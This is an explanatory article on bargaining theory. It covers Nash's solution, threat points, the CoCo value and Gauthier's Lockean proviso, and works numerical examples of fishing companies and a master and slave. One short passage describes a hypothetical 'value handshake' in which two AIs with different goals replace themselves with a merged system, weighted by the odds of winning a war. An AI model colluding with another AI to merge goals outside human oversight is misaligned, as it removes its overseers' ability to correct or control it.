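# No-interaction and Lockean-proviso baselines for bargaining without threats

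## Bargaining, fallback outcomes and threats

Bargaining theory, a part of game theory and economics, studies how parties divide the gains from an agreement. In a wage negotiation, a trade treaty or the sale of a house, many different deals would leave both sides better off than no deal, but the sides disagree about which to choose. The terms depend heavily on what each side would get without an agreement. Economists call that pair of payoffs the disagreement point, or fallback, and a party with a good fallback can hold out for more.

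Each party has a reason to tamper with the fallback, because it gains by improving its own prospects outside the deal or by worsening the other side's, which is what a threat does. One proposed remedy is to set the fallback by rule at what each party could achieve if the other did not exist or did not affect it. The philosopher David Gauthier built a no-interaction baseline of this kind from John Locke's proviso on acquiring property. It is unclear how to compute such a baseline when both parties could use the same resource, or whether it still favours whichever party gained power earlier.

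### Nash's solution

Game theorists describe a two-party bargaining problem by its feasible set and its disagreement point. The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs the parties could bring about together, including by tossing a coin between two deals. The disagreement point, d = (d1, d2), is the pair of payoffs from which the parties measure their gains. Payoffs are utilities, numbers that represent how strongly a party prefers one prospect to another.

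John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) proposes choosing the point (x1, x2) in the feasible set that maximizes the product of the two gains, (x1 − d1)(x2 − d2). In his example, Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat, and neither has any money. If they do not trade, each keeps his own things, which Nash counts as zero for both. In the solution, Bill gives Jack everything except the box and gets everything except the hat. By Nash's table of values, Bill gives up 8 units of utility and gets 20, a gain of 12, while Jack gives up 4 and gets 9, a gain of 5. The product is 60, and no other swap gives a larger one.

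Nash derived the product rule from a few conditions that any reasonable solution should meet. The parties never settle on a deal when another would be better for both. If their positions are symmetrical, they gain equally. Removing deals they would not have chosen does not change their choice. Utility scales are arbitrary, so doubling all of Bill's numbers must not change who gets the knife.

The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that the fallback is at (0, 0) and the feasible point with the greatest product of utilities is at (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities that sum to more than 2, because some lottery between that point and (1, 1) would give a greater product. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetrical set in which (1, 1) is the best equal outcome. By symmetry, (1, 1) is the solution for the larger set, and it remains the solution when the extra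 options are removed.

Ken Binmore's *Social Contract II* (1988) treats Nash's rule strictly as a prediction of what self-interested bargainers would agree on under ideal conditions. Binmore thinks the rule has no merit as an ethical concept because it rules out comparing one person's utility with another's. He bases the prediction on models of haggling, including one in which the parties take turns making offers and both lose from delay. If they are equally impatient, the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the time between offers shrinks. Binmore's reading matters for any no-interaction baseline because the fallback that best predicts a deal may differ from the one that would make a deal fair.

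### Dividing a sum of money

Suppose now that the parties can pay each other in a unit that both value equally, an assumption economists call transferable utility. In *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games*, Kalai and Kalai (2010) describe it as payoffs in money, where x dollars are worth exactly x units of utility to either player. Then the only feature of the feasible set that matters is S, the largest total that the parties can produce together. Whatever the split, they do best to produce S and then adjust the shares with a side payment.

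Since x2 = S − x1, the product of the gains is (x1 − d1)(S − x1 − d2). Its two factors always add up to S − d1 − d2, and a product of two numbers with a fixed sum is greatest when the numbers are equal. Setting them equal gives

x1 = (S + d1 − d2)/2

x2 = (S − d1 + d2)/2

Each party gets its fallback payoff plus half of the surplus, S − d1 − d2, where S is the total payoff from the best joint outcome and d1 and d2 are the two fallback payoffs. If Bill and Jack had money worth one unit of utility per dollar to both, trade could create a total gain of 18, and each would gain 9.

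The fallback payoffs enter these formulas only through their difference, d1 − d2, so lowering both by the same amount doesn't change the shares, however bad the fallback becomes. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) includes a game in which one of two players can veto a project worth 1 to each of them. A veto would lower both players' payoffs equally, so the power to veto gives its holder no advantage, and each player still gets 1.

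Suppose two fishing companies, A and B, share a lake. They can earn a total of 100 a year by pooling their boats. If each kept to its own shore and neither disturbed the other, A would earn 40 and B would earn 20. Pooling therefore produces a surplus of 40 over that fallback. Each company gets half the surplus, so A receives 60 and B receives 40.

Without a deal, though, the companies would probably not keep to their own shores. Suppose each does whatever is best for itself given what the other does (a Nash equilibrium, which is different from Nash's bargaining solution), and the race for fish leaves A with 35 and B with 5. Neither company has made a threat, but the rivalry lowers A's payoff by only 5 and B's by 15. The difference between the fallback payoffs therefore grows from 20 to 30, and the split moves to 65 and 35.

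A can do better still by threatening to harm B. Suppose A can send its boats to cut B's nets, which would lower A's payoff by 15 in lost fishing and B's by 45. The fallback is now (20, −40), the difference is 60, and A gets 80 and B gets 20.

| Fallback | d1 | d2 | d1 − d2 | Surplus | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Ordinary hostile equilibrium | 35 | 5 | 30 | 60 | 65 | 35 |
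| Threat point | 20 | −40 | 60 | 120 | 80 | 20 |

The boats do the same work in every row, and only the side payment changes. Under threat, B receives 20, the same amount it would earn if A left it alone, so A takes the entire gain from cooperation over undisturbed fishing. If the net-cutting had cost B 55 instead of 45, A would have received 85 and B 15, and B would have accepted a deal that left it poorer than fishing undisturbed.

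### Threats as moves in the game

In his first paper on bargaining, Nash did not have to deal with threats such as cutting nets. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats can play a role. Kohlberg and Neyman describe the game as having two stages. First, each party declares a threat, the action it will take if the talks break down, and the two threats together determine the fallback. Then the parties coordinate on an efficient outcome and share the gains over that fallback.

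Both companies can foresee the second stage when they choose in the first. With transferable utility, A knows that it will receive (S + d1 − d2)/2, so it tries to make d1 − d2 as large as possible, while B tries to make it as small as possible. The resulting fallback is the threat point. Each company picks its fallback action for the effect on the deal, not because it would like the consequences.

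By the formula, threatening an action that would lower the threatener's payoff by c and the target's by h raises the threatener's share by (h − c)/2, so a threat is worthwhile whenever it would hurt the target more than the threatener. The threat of net-cutting raises A's share by (45 − 15)/2 = 15. If B had a reprisal that would lower A's payoff by 5 and B's own by 10, planning to use it would lower B's share by 2.5, so B would leave it out of its plans. If carrying out a threat would not hurt the threatener at all, the threatener gains half the harm the target would suffer. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, by the pseudonymous Diffractor (2022), gives the example of an option that its owner is indifferent to using and the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid, which should bring the owner $500.

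Threat power can be hard to see. Kohlberg and Neyman give a game in which the first player chooses a row and the second a column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| Bottom | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

The variable-threat solution gives the first player 2 and the second player 1, although the symmetrical set of possible payoffs and the fact that each player can guarantee itself only 0 would suggest an even split of 1.5 each. The first player chooses the row, and it is 1 ahead everywhere in the top row and 1 behind everywhere in the bottom row. It can therefore secure a difference of 1 whatever the second player does, and dividing the best total, S = 3, with that difference gives 2 and 1.

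For games with side payments, Kalai and Kalai named this solution the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. To compute it, each pair of payoffs is replaced by two numbers, their average and half their difference. Both players want the average to be as high as possible, so the calculation uses its highest value anywhere in the game. Their interests in the half-difference are opposed, so the calculation uses its value when each plays its best against the other. One player gets the sum of these two values, and the other gets the average minus the half-difference. The fishing companies therefore get 50 + 30 = 80 and 50 − 30 = 20.

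*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives a gentler example, in which two hot-dog sellers choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first makes $3 per customer and the second $1, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same place. Without cooperating, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. Their joint profit is highest with the first seller at the beach and the second at the airport, where they earn $600 and $80. Half of that total is $340, and half the difference between their profits when both are at the beach is $100. The CoCo value is therefore $440 for the first seller and $240 for the second, so the first pays the second $160. In this game the threat point is also the ordinary equilibrium, so neither seller has to plan a spiteful move.

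The major theories of bargaining with variable threats all give the 80–20 split on the lake. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) points out that these theories agree when two fully informed players can make side payments. Kalai and Kalai also derive the value from a few conditions, including that an additional option can never lower a player's payoff. Diffractor singles out this condition as the one to give up.

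A threat can even leave its target worse off than if the players had never negotiated. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, constructs a game without side payments whose ordinary equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 3. The second player can threaten an action that would lower its own payoff by 1 and the first player's by 6, which moves the fallback to (−3, 2). Nash's rule then selects a deal that gives the second player 4.75 and the first player 2.5, which is less than the first player gets in the ordinary equilibrium.

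If the talks fail, A earns 35 by fishing normally and 20 by cutting the nets, so it will fish unless something binds it to its threat. Gauthier concluded from reasoning of this kind that the most damaging threats are idle. Binmore thinks this conclusion is too hasty. Rational bargainers never carry out their threats because they always reach agreement, but what they agree on still depends on what would have happened otherwise. He also criticizes the threat game, because announcing a commitment is not the same as making one, and anyone who assumes binding threats must explain what enforces them. If B sees no such mechanism, the fallback reverts to (35, 5) and A loses its extra 15. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, study parties who meet repeatedly and can sign contracts, and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem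 there than in Nash's one-off game.

### Three meanings of "without a deal"

People who propose a fallback often describe it as what each party would have "without the other", by which they may mean any of three things.

They may mean that the other party never existed. Company A would then have had the whole lake, including B's shore, and might well have earned more than 40.

They may mean that the other party exists but does not interfere. B still has its boats and shore and catches its own fish, but does nothing to A. The figures of 40 and 20 describe this case. Someone has to decide what counts as interference, since fish that B catches on its own shore might otherwise have swum to A's. Non-existence and non-interference both yield a no-interaction baseline, and on a lake with room for everyone the two may give nearly the same numbers.

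Or they may mean that the talks fail. The non-agreement outcome is what would actually result from the parties' next actions. For the fishing companies, it is (35, 5) if A cannot commit itself to sabotage and (20, −40) if it can.

Nash could ignore these distinctions in his 1950 paper because he assumed that nobody can affect another person's well-being without that person's consent. Bill has the same five things whether Jack leaves him alone or haggles and then walks off. He also has them if Jack never existed, provided that the pen and the knife vanish along with Jack. The three cases are no longer equivalent once the parties can hurt each other or want the same things.

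Binmore distinguishes two outcomes that could serve as the fallback. The impasse point is what the parties receive while they are still haggling (during a strike, for instance), and the exit point is what they receive after one of them walks away for good. Labour economists traditionally use the exit point. In the alternating-offers model, the fallback is the impasse point, and the exit payoffs only set a minimum for each party. Suppose that both fishing companies keep their boats in harbour while they talk, so neither earns anything during an impasse, and that walking away leads to their ordinary rivalry, which pays A 35 and B 5. If they are equally patient, the model predicts that they split the 100 evenly, because 50 is more than either could get by leaving. If leaving were worth 60 to A instead of 35, A would get exactly 60. With the exit point as the fallback, the original payoffs would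 lead to a split of 65 for A and 35 for B.

The non-agreement outcome has the advantage of being a claim about real behaviour, but people can seldom check it. A commenter on Diffractor's post noted that when the parties agree, nobody learns how the conflict they avoided would have ended, and suggested basing the fallback on cases where bargaining broke down.

The choice of counterfactual also affects the terms of a value handshake, in which AI systems with different goals agree to pursue a merged goal instead of fighting. LessWrong's *Values handshakes* quotes an example by the writer Scott Alexander, in which an AI whose goal is to make paperclips has a 60% chance of winning a war against one whose goal is to make thumbtacks, and the two replace themselves with a single system that pursues a 60–40 mix of their goals. Those weights assume that the fallback is war. If the two systems instead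 measured their gains from a baseline of mutual non-interference, they could agree on a very different mix.

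## Gauthier's proviso and the freed slaves

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tries to derive morality from the bargains that rational, self-interested people would make. His theory needs a fallback, which he calls the initial bargaining position, and in chapter VII he argues about where it should lie. The economist James Buchanan had started from what each person would hold if nobody cooperated and everyone took what he could. John Harsanyi, a game theorist who extended Nash's work, had started from the threat point. Gauthier rejects both because either fallback can include gains that one party made by harming the other. He thinks people have no good reason to keep a bargain that starts from such a position, and he argues this with a story about masters and slaves.

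### A bargain that starts from slavery

The masters live off the slaves' labour, but they have to keep the slaves under guard, and people who work out of fear work badly. Both sides would gain if the slaves served willingly and the masters gave up coercion, so they strike a bargain with slavery as the fallback. The slaves agree to go on serving in return for better treatment. But once the masters have given up the means of coercion, the freed slaves have no reason to serve, because they accepted the terms to escape that coercion.

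Suppose a master has one slave. Under coercion, the master gets 60 a year after paying for guards, and the slave gets 10. If they worked together freely, they could produce 100. If they had never met, each would have made 30 working alone.

With slavery as the fallback, (60, 10), the surplus is 30, and an even split of it gives the master 75 and the slave 25. The slave agrees because 25 is better than 10. Once he is free, he leaves, because he could make 30 on his own and gets only 25 by serving. If the two had started from what each would have in the other's absence, (30, 30), the surplus would have been 40 and each would have received 50, so neither could have done better by leaving.

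Gauthier distinguishes accepting a deal from complying with it. He writes that if you seize what I have made and then say "let's make a deal", I may have to accept, but I will not comply voluntarily (quoted on the blog Crawl Across the Ocean, *24. Morals by Agreement*, 2009).

If slavery had left the master with 50 and the slave with 20, the bargain would have given the master 65 and the slave 35, and the freed slave would have earned more by serving than by leaving. He could still refuse those terms and hold out for 50. Gauthier needs him to refuse, and argues that rational people are "narrowly compliant", meaning that they keep only bargains that are close to fair. Gauthier grants that people will go along with an unfair deal if it is better than nothing. Crawl Across the Ocean gives the example of South Africa, where apartheid ended without anyone first undoing every act of colonialism.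 But Gauthier expects such cooperation to be unstable, because it depends on ideology, entrenched history or one side's superior technology.

The story also assumes that the coercion has really ended. If the master could call the guards back, the slave would still be choosing between 25 and 10. Whether a master who gets 60 by coercion would settle for 50 is a separate question.

### Buchanan's natural distribution and the threat point

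Paul Torek's *Liberties, Not Rights* (1994) describes the model behind Buchanan's proposal in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). There are two people and one scarce good, a fixed amount of which falls from the sky onto each of them. Each can spend effort taking what fell on the other and guarding what fell on himself. The contest eventually settles, and Buchanan calls the resulting holdings the natural distribution. Both people would gain from a truce that spared them the effort. If they bargain from the natural distribution, the better predator gets the larger share.

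Suppose two people each receive 50 units. If they fight, the stronger ends up with 45 and the weaker with 25, so fighting wastes 30. A truce that splits this 30 equally gives them 60 and 40, so the weaker person hands over 10 of his original units. Gauthier thinks this transfer would be irrational for the weaker person, because it would let a predator keep benefiting from predation after he had stopped and would encourage others to prey on people before bargaining with them. Gauthier also thinks the weaker person need not fear a return to fighting, since nobody would gain from it. That holds with these numbers, because the stronger person gets 45 by fighting and 50 by leaving the other alone. But the stronger person would gain from fighting if it left him with more than 50, as a master gains from slavery.

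Gauthier rejects the threat point for essentially the same reason. Suppose the master threatens to punish the slave if the talks fail, which would leave the master 5 worse off and the slave 25 worse off. The fallback moves from (60, 10) to (55, −15), and the slave's share drops to 15, so once free he has even less reason to stay.

| Fallback | Master's payoff | Slave's payoff | Surplus | Master's share | Slave's share |
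|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat point | 55 | −15 | 60 | 85 | 15 |
| Slavery | 60 | 10 | 30 | 75 | 25 |
| Absence of the other | 30 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 50 |

### Minimax relative concession

The shares in the table come from an even split of the surplus, which is what Nash's rule recommends when the parties can make side payments. Gauthier has a rule of his own, minimax relative concession. Each party begins by claiming the most it could get while leaving the other with no less than its fallback. Its relative concession is the part of its possible gain that it gives up:

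relative concession = (claim − share) / (claim − fallback payoff)

A party's relative concession is 0 if it gets its whole claim and 1 if it gets only its fallback. The rule selects the deal that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible.

With slavery as the fallback, the master claims 100 − 10 = 90 and the slave claims 100 − 60 = 40. If the master gets 75 and the slave gets 25, the master concedes (90 − 75)/(90 − 60) = 1/2 and the slave concedes (40 − 25)/(40 − 10) = 1/2. Any other division of the 100 would make one of them concede more than 1/2. With absence as the fallback, both claim 70, and if they get 50 each, each concedes (70 − 50)/(70 − 30) = 1/2.

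Gauthier's rule agrees with Nash's whenever the two parties can make side payments. Each party's claim then exceeds its fallback by exactly the surplus, so the two relative concessions always add up to 1. The larger concession is smallest when both are a half, which splits the surplus equally, as Nash's rule does.

Without side payments, the rules can diverge. Suppose two people with a fallback of (0, 0) can choose among deals worth (0, 10), (8, 6) and (10, 0), or a lottery over them. Nash's rule selects (8, 6), which maximizes the product of their gains, at 48. Under Gauthier's rule, each claims 10, and they settle on a lottery that gives them (8, 6) with probability 5/6 and (0, 10) otherwise, so each gets about 6.7 on average.

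The argument for the rule goes back to Gauthier's *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* (1979). No deal is possible unless someone concedes at least the minimax amount. A policy that is rational for one bargainer is rational for all, so if conceding that much were irrational, nobody would do it, and everyone would lose the gains from agreement. It is therefore rational to concede the minimax amount, and irrational to concede more than a deal requires.

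Torek finds an awkward point in the later defence of the rule. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier writes that a bargainer with more at stake feels more pressure to agree. That pressure is the fear of getting no deal, which Buchanan also relies on to keep the weaker person paying.

Minimax relative concession takes the fallback as given, and in 1979 Gauthier did not think that rational choice could supply a fair one. He imagined two islands, one home to the Purple People, who have managed their resources well, and the other to the Green People, who are close to collapse. The Purples could wipe out the Greens without risking retaliation. If the fallback is what would happen without an agreement, the Purples would do best to kill the Greens and take their land, and they have no reason to bargain. Gauthier thought this would be wrong even if the Purples cared nothing for the Greens. He said that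 explaining why required something like the Lockean proviso, which he then placed outside the theory of rational choice but tries to bring within it in *Morals by Agreement*.

### From Locke's proviso to Gauthier's

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people own their bodies and their labour, and so come to own unclaimed things by working on them, on the conditions that they do not let those things go to waste and that they leave "enough, and as good" for everyone else. Taken literally, the second condition would stop anyone from acquiring anything scarce, because each acquisition leaves less for others.

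Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) keeps the purpose of Locke's condition but not its wording. Nozick's proviso is meant "to ensure that the situation of others is not worsened" (quoted in Hubin and Lambeth, *Providing for Rights*, 1988). Under it, a person who takes an unowned thing gets no permanent right to it if those who can no longer use it are worse off as a result.

Gauthier extends the Lockean proviso from acquiring property to everything that prospective partners do to each other before they reach a deal, including theft and slavery. His version, as Lehning (1990) reports it in *Right constraints*, forbids making anyone else worse off, but adds an exception for when doing so "is necessary to avoid worsening one's own position". His shorter version rules out "bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another". He takes this to be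 what people mean by not taking advantage.

The exception covers cases where somebody has to lose. Nozick's version would require a person to accept any loss himself before imposing one on someone else, which Gauthier thinks is too much to ask. A person who relies on the exception must still keep the other's loss as small as he can. Hubin and Lambeth object that this sets no limit on the size of the harm. The exception would let me burn down a neighbour's house if that were the only way to save my fence. They would also require the harm to be proportionate to the loss it prevents, and nothing in Gauthier's argument seems to prevent him from accepting this.

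Gauthier defines "better" and "worse" by comparison with what each person could have expected in the other's absence. I worsen your situation if you end up with less than you could have expected without me, and I better my own if I end up with more than I could have expected without you. The master has 60 and would have had 30 without the slave, while the slave has 10 and would have had 30 without the master. The master has bettered himself by worsening the slave's position, so he violates the proviso. Merely failing to help someone does not worsen their situation. If I don't rescue a drowning stranger, he is no worse off than if I had never been there.

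The proviso rules out some fallbacks but does not always leave only one. Nobody may start the bargaining with less than he would have had in the others' absence, but people who already trade peacefully might start with more. The blog Hands and Cities, which takes absence to mean roughly that the other party does not exist, finds no clear answer in Gauthier about which permitted starting point the bargainers should use. In the master's case, (30, 30) is the obvious choice because all interaction between the two men has been coercive.

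### Whose absence, and for how long?

Hubin and Lambeth show how easily the standard gives the wrong answer. They imagine an area with two slave owners, one cruel and the other crueller. If the first owner vanished, the second would take his slaves and treat them worse, so by Gauthier's test the first owner does not worsen their situation.

Suppose the crueller owner would leave the slave with 5. Without the first master, the slave would then have 5 instead of 30, so the fallback would be (30, 5). An even split of the surplus gives the master 62.5 and the slave 37.5. The master gets 12.5 more than he would if the crueller owner did not live nearby.

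One repair is to imagine the slave free of everyone's coercion, not just one master's. That restores (30, 30), but it relies on a prior idea of coercion, which Gauthier had hoped the comparison with absence would make unnecessary.

The length of the absence also matters. If absence means that the other person never existed, a parent could treat a child very badly without worsening the child's situation, because the child would not exist without the parent. If it means a moment's absence, the proviso becomes too strict. When two people who have often helped each other compete for an object, the loser would have been better off without the winner just then, and the winner may be better off for having beaten someone, perhaps in reputation. Winning would then violate the proviso.

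### Waste in the river

Gauthier's own test case involves two people who fish the same river. The one upstream throws his waste into the water and kills many of the fish downstream. Gauthier thinks this need not violate the proviso. The upstream fisher harms his neighbour, but he would have dumped the waste even if nobody had lived downstream, so he gains nothing from the neighbour's presence.

Suppose each fisher would catch fish worth 40 with the river to himself. The upstream fisher's waste reduces the downstream catch to 25 and leaves his own at 40. He could haul the waste away at a cost of 6.

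The verdict changes when the two begin to trade. The pollution leaves the downstream fisher short of fish, so he buys more from the upstream fisher and pays a higher price. If the upstream fisher ends up with 43, he is 3 better off than he would be alone, partly because of the damage he did. As Torek explains, Gauthier holds that people who intend to enter a market must fully compensate each other for the costs they impose.

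This duty changes the fallback considerably. If dumping is permissible, the two start from (40, 25). Hauling the waste away would raise their total from 65 to 74, and an even split of the extra 9 gives them 44.5 and 29.5. The downstream fisher therefore pays the polluter 10.5 a year for clean water. If the polluter must instead pay for the damage of 15, it is cheaper for him to spend 6 on hauling. The two then start from (34, 40), which already totals 74, so they have nothing left to bargain about.

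The upstream fisher's 34 is less than the 40 he would have alone on the river, so the duty to compensate requires more of him than the comparison with absence does. If only that comparison applied, he could plead the exception and keep dumping.

### Rights to one's body and abilities

Gauthier uses the proviso to work out what people own before they bargain, beginning with their bodies and abilities. A person living alone can use his own body and abilities but nobody else's. Continuing to use them when other people are around makes him no better off than he would be alone. But if he uses another person's, he is better off and interferes with her use of them, which the proviso forbids. Each person therefore has an exclusive right to his own body and abilities.

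Hubin and Lambeth reply that using someone's body need not interfere with that person's own use of it. They imagine a Dr. Demento, who has a drug that puts people into a trance for eight hours and leaves them with no need for sleep. At night he makes them work in his laboratory. They suffer no ill effects and never find out. He gains from their presence, and their waking lives go exactly as they would have gone without him.

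Gauthier's critics offer a reply on his behalf. He measures a person's situation by how far it satisfies her preferences, and people presumably prefer that nobody use their bodies in this way, so such use makes them worse off even if they never learn of it. But if every preference counts, a father who raised his children to want only to serve him would not violate the proviso, because they would get more of what they want with him than without him. Yet he is plainly taking advantage of them.

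Counting every preference can also make innocent behaviour a violation. Two farmers, McDonald and McDougal, work opposite ends of a valley, and McDonald is much the better farmer. Each would most like to outdo a neighbour, next to have the valley to himself, and least to be outdone. Suppose McDonald's position is worth 50 to him if he is alone and 55 if McDougal is there, while McDougal's is worth 20 to him if he is alone and 15 if McDonald is there. McDonald is 5 better off and McDougal 5 worse off than in the other's absence, so McDonald violates the proviso by farming well. To use his full abilities, he has to compensate McDougal in return for his consent, and he may end up worse off than if he had the valley to himself. Hubin and Lambeth extend the case to two castaways on separate islands who never learn of each other's existence. If both have this kind of preference, the energetic one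 wrongs the lazy one by working hard.

Gauthier can reply that he applies the proviso only to people who take no interest in how others fare. His critics think this assumption is unrealistic, because anyone who wants to gain in a competitive world has reason to care about being richer or stronger than others. They add that a bargain based on preferences people don't have gives them no reason to keep it. They also report that the philosopher Jan Narveson thinks the vast majority of people care little about relative position.

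It seems reasonable to exclude envy and spite when setting a fallback, because otherwise a party could improve its terms simply by resenting the other party more. The drawback is that the numbers in the fallback then leave out some of what the parties want.

### Rights to labour and land

The argument then extends from a person's powers to what he makes with them. If I grow a crop and you seize it, you violate the proviso, because you are better off than you would be without me and I am worse off than I would be without you. But my right to the crop is limited, since you may take it if you compensate me fully. Suppose the crop is worth 10 to me, counting my effort and the use I had planned, and I could have sold it to you for 14. Before we have a market, full compensation is only 10.

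Torek argues that the proviso gives the grower even less than this, because a crop comes from land as well as labour, and without the grower someone else could have used the land. Suppose an island has one fertile plot, which yields 20, and one poor plot, which yields 12. He farms the fertile plot and she farms the poor one. Without him she would have farmed the fertile plot and harvested 20. If she takes 8 from him, she is no better off than that, so she has not bettered herself through him and owes him nothing. If he were so bad at farming that he got only 7 from the fertile plot, she could take his whole crop and still have only 19.

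He can make the same argument, since he would have had 20 without her. The proviso leaves both of them free to seek the 8.

The same objection applies to the good that falls from the sky in Buchanan's model. Gauthier assumes that each person should keep what falls on him. But if you were not there, your portion would land on the ground and I would pick it up, so taking it from you leaves me no better off than I would be in your absence. Torek concludes that where the good falls has no rational or moral significance.

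Gauthier might answer by reading absence as non-interference. If the neighbour stays on the fertile plot and leaves her alone, she has 12, and taking 8 of his harvest makes her better off at his expense. This preserves the grower's right, but only by treating the plot as already his, when a right to the land was supposed to be the argument's conclusion.

Gauthier argues for exclusive rights to land with the example of Eve, who lives on an island that several families use in common. Suppose four families share twelve fields that yield 10 each, so each family gets 30. Eve asks for exclusive rights to two fields and gives up her claim to the rest. Because she can count on keeping them, she farms her two fields more intensively and gets 25 from each, or 50 in all. The other three families share ten fields and get about 33 each. Everyone gains, so Eve's claim does not violate the proviso. Anyone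 who restored common use would push the others back to 30, which Gauthier thinks would violate the proviso.

Without Eve on the island, though, the other three families would have had all twelve fields and 40 each. Gauthier doesn't count this against her, because he now compares her enclosure with common use and no longer with her absence. As Lehning describes the method, the proviso guarantees each person at every stage as much as she could expect from the stage before.

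Torek thinks this part of the argument is circular. Eve gets 50 only because the others keep off her fields. If they have a duty to keep off, Gauthier has assumed the right he set out to prove, and if they merely happen to keep off, they can change their minds. Torek imagines a neighbour, Proudhon, who takes some of Eve's produce and pays her in full for her labour and for the use she had planned. Eve is no worse off than if Proudhon did not exist. The other families may lose if common use returns, but Proudhon gains nothing through them, so he does not take advantage of them either. Gauthier could insist that Proudhon pay whatever price Eve chooses to accept, but the proviso cannot require this, because Proudhon's absence would not give her the power to charge him that price.

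Lehning asks why a theory of morals by agreement should settle rights before anyone has agreed to anything. Talents and holdings largely determine the final shares. If the master could make only 15 by his own work and the slave could make 45, the absence fallback would give them 35 and 65. Lehning would have the parties agree on their rights first and then on how to divide the gains from cooperation. Gauthier replies that people can't bargain until it is clear what each of them brings. That is true of any bargain, but it doesn't show that the proviso must determine what each person brings, and an earlier agreement about rights would need its own fallback.

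These objections leave the case of the freed slave largely intact, because his labour is his own and the master could not have had it if the slave had been absent. The case of land is harder for Gauthier. Torek grants that Gauthier could still apply his bargaining theory to whatever starting position the proviso supports, but he thinks that position gives people broad freedom to use natural resources and little protection from others who want the same ones. They may compete for a field until each finds it worthwhile to defend the land he is using but not to attack his neighbour's. Each person's holdings then depend on how well he can seize and guard land, as in Buchanan's natural distribution. Gauthier could avoid this by treating any interference with land in use as aggression, a repair that Torek himself considers. But he would then have to say what counts as using a field, and he would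 be assuming most of the property rights he wanted to derive.

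## Whether a stronger party would accept a fallback without threats

Even if Gauthier could settle who owns what without circular reasoning, the master and slave in his example would still have to agree on a starting point for their bargain. The master gets 60 a year by coercion, so he has no obvious reason to accept the 50 that the absence fallback would give him.

The philosopher Paul Viminitz raised this objection in a general form in 2016. A rational party compares a deal with what would happen if the two sides failed to agree, not with how it would have fared if they had never met, because never having met is not one of its options.

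### What failed talks would bring

In the example of the fishing companies' lake, the strength of the objection depends on what would happen if the companies failed to agree. Starting from the no-interaction baseline of (40, 20), they divide their joint 100 a year into 60 for A and 40 for B.

Suppose A has grown much stronger, and an open struggle would now leave it with 65 and B with 5. A will turn down the 60 it would get from the no-interaction split. If B insists on that split, the talks fail and the companies earn 70 between them instead of 100. If they bargain from (65, 5), A gets 80 and B gets 20. They could also keep the no-interaction baseline but guarantee each company at least what it would get if the talks failed, much as Binmore treats the payoffs from walking away. A would then get 65 and B 35. B does much better than 20, but A still gets 5 more than it would without the guarantee,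 purely because it would do well in a fight.

The position is different if failure would bring (20, −40) because A has threatened to cut B's nets. A prefers 60 to 20, so on Viminitz's comparison it has no reason to choose failure over the no-interaction split. But A would like the 80 that the threat could win. Holding out brings A 80 if B gives in and 20 if B doesn't, which on average beats a certain 60 only if B gives in more than two-thirds of the time. B gets 20 by giving in. If it refuses, it gets 40 if A was bluffing and −40 if A was not, so refusing is better on average only if the chance that A will carry out the threat is below a quarter.

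B can therefore protect itself against the net-cutting by becoming known as a company that never gives in, since A would then do best to take 60. The same reputation wouldn't protect B against a rival that would get 65 from a fight, because that rival would rather fight than take 60. Only something outside the two companies' dealings, such as the loss of other business, could lead it to accept 60.

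### Refusing to deal with coercers

Gauthier's reply to the objection relies on that kind of loss. If people are narrowly compliant, a coercer gains by coercion but loses partnerships.

Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, reconstructs the argument. People can shape their own dispositions, and others have a reasonable chance of detecting them. A broadly compliant person joins any scheme that leaves him better off than no cooperation at all. If everyone were broadly compliant, some people would benefit from insisting on most of the gains, since the rest would always accept very little. A narrowly compliant person cooperates only for a share that is at least fair, so nobody gains by pressing him for more. If A would lose partnerships worth more than 5 a year by struggling with B, A does better to accept 60.

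Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman found a gap in this argument, which Koons presents as a prisoner's dilemma. Anyone who boycotts coercers gives up deals that are worth something, even if they are bad, and one person's refusal hardly affects how many coercers there are. In Koons's figures, two people get 2 each if both are narrowly compliant and refuse to deal with coercers, and 1 each if both are broadly compliant and deal with them. If only one is narrowly compliant, he gets 0 and the other gets 3. Each does better by dealing with coercers whatever the other does, so the boycott fails.

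Koons repairs this by extending the boycott to people who won't join it. Someone with "recursively narrow compliance" cooperates only if he gets at least a fair share and all his partners have the same disposition. To avoid circularity, Koons defines the disposition in levels. A person at level 0 insists on a fair share. A person at level 1 also insists that his partners be at level 0, a person at level 2 insists that they be at level 1, and so on. Someone with the full disposition meets the requirements of every level. Anyone who deals with coercers now loses his fair-minded partners, and the payoffs become 3 each if both boycott and 2 each if neither does. If only one boycotts, he gets 0 and the other gets 1.

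Nobody gains by being the only person to leave such a boycott or the only one to start it. Two people who both deal with coercers get 2 each, and the first to stop would fall to 0. The repair therefore shows that a boycott can last once most people have joined it, but not how it would begin. It also assumes that the coercer needs the people boycotting him. Gauthier allows that a party with superior technology may get its way regardless. His argument assumes that the parties are equally rational, and he counts better technology as a kind of greater rationality because it helps its owner achieve his ends.

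Narveson, whose libertarian theory builds on Gauthier's, defends the proviso as something people would agree to for their own advantage. He argues that everyone is open to attack and has to spend effort on defence, so everyone gains if all stop preying on one another. This argument works on the lake when ordinary rivalry leaves the companies with (35, 5), because leaving each other alone raises their payoffs to 40 and 20. It fails when a struggle would leave them with (65, 5), because A would lose 25 by a truce. The argument therefore requires that people be roughly equal in their power to hurt each other, or at least that the winner of a fight lose more than he gains.

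### Which standard of fairness?
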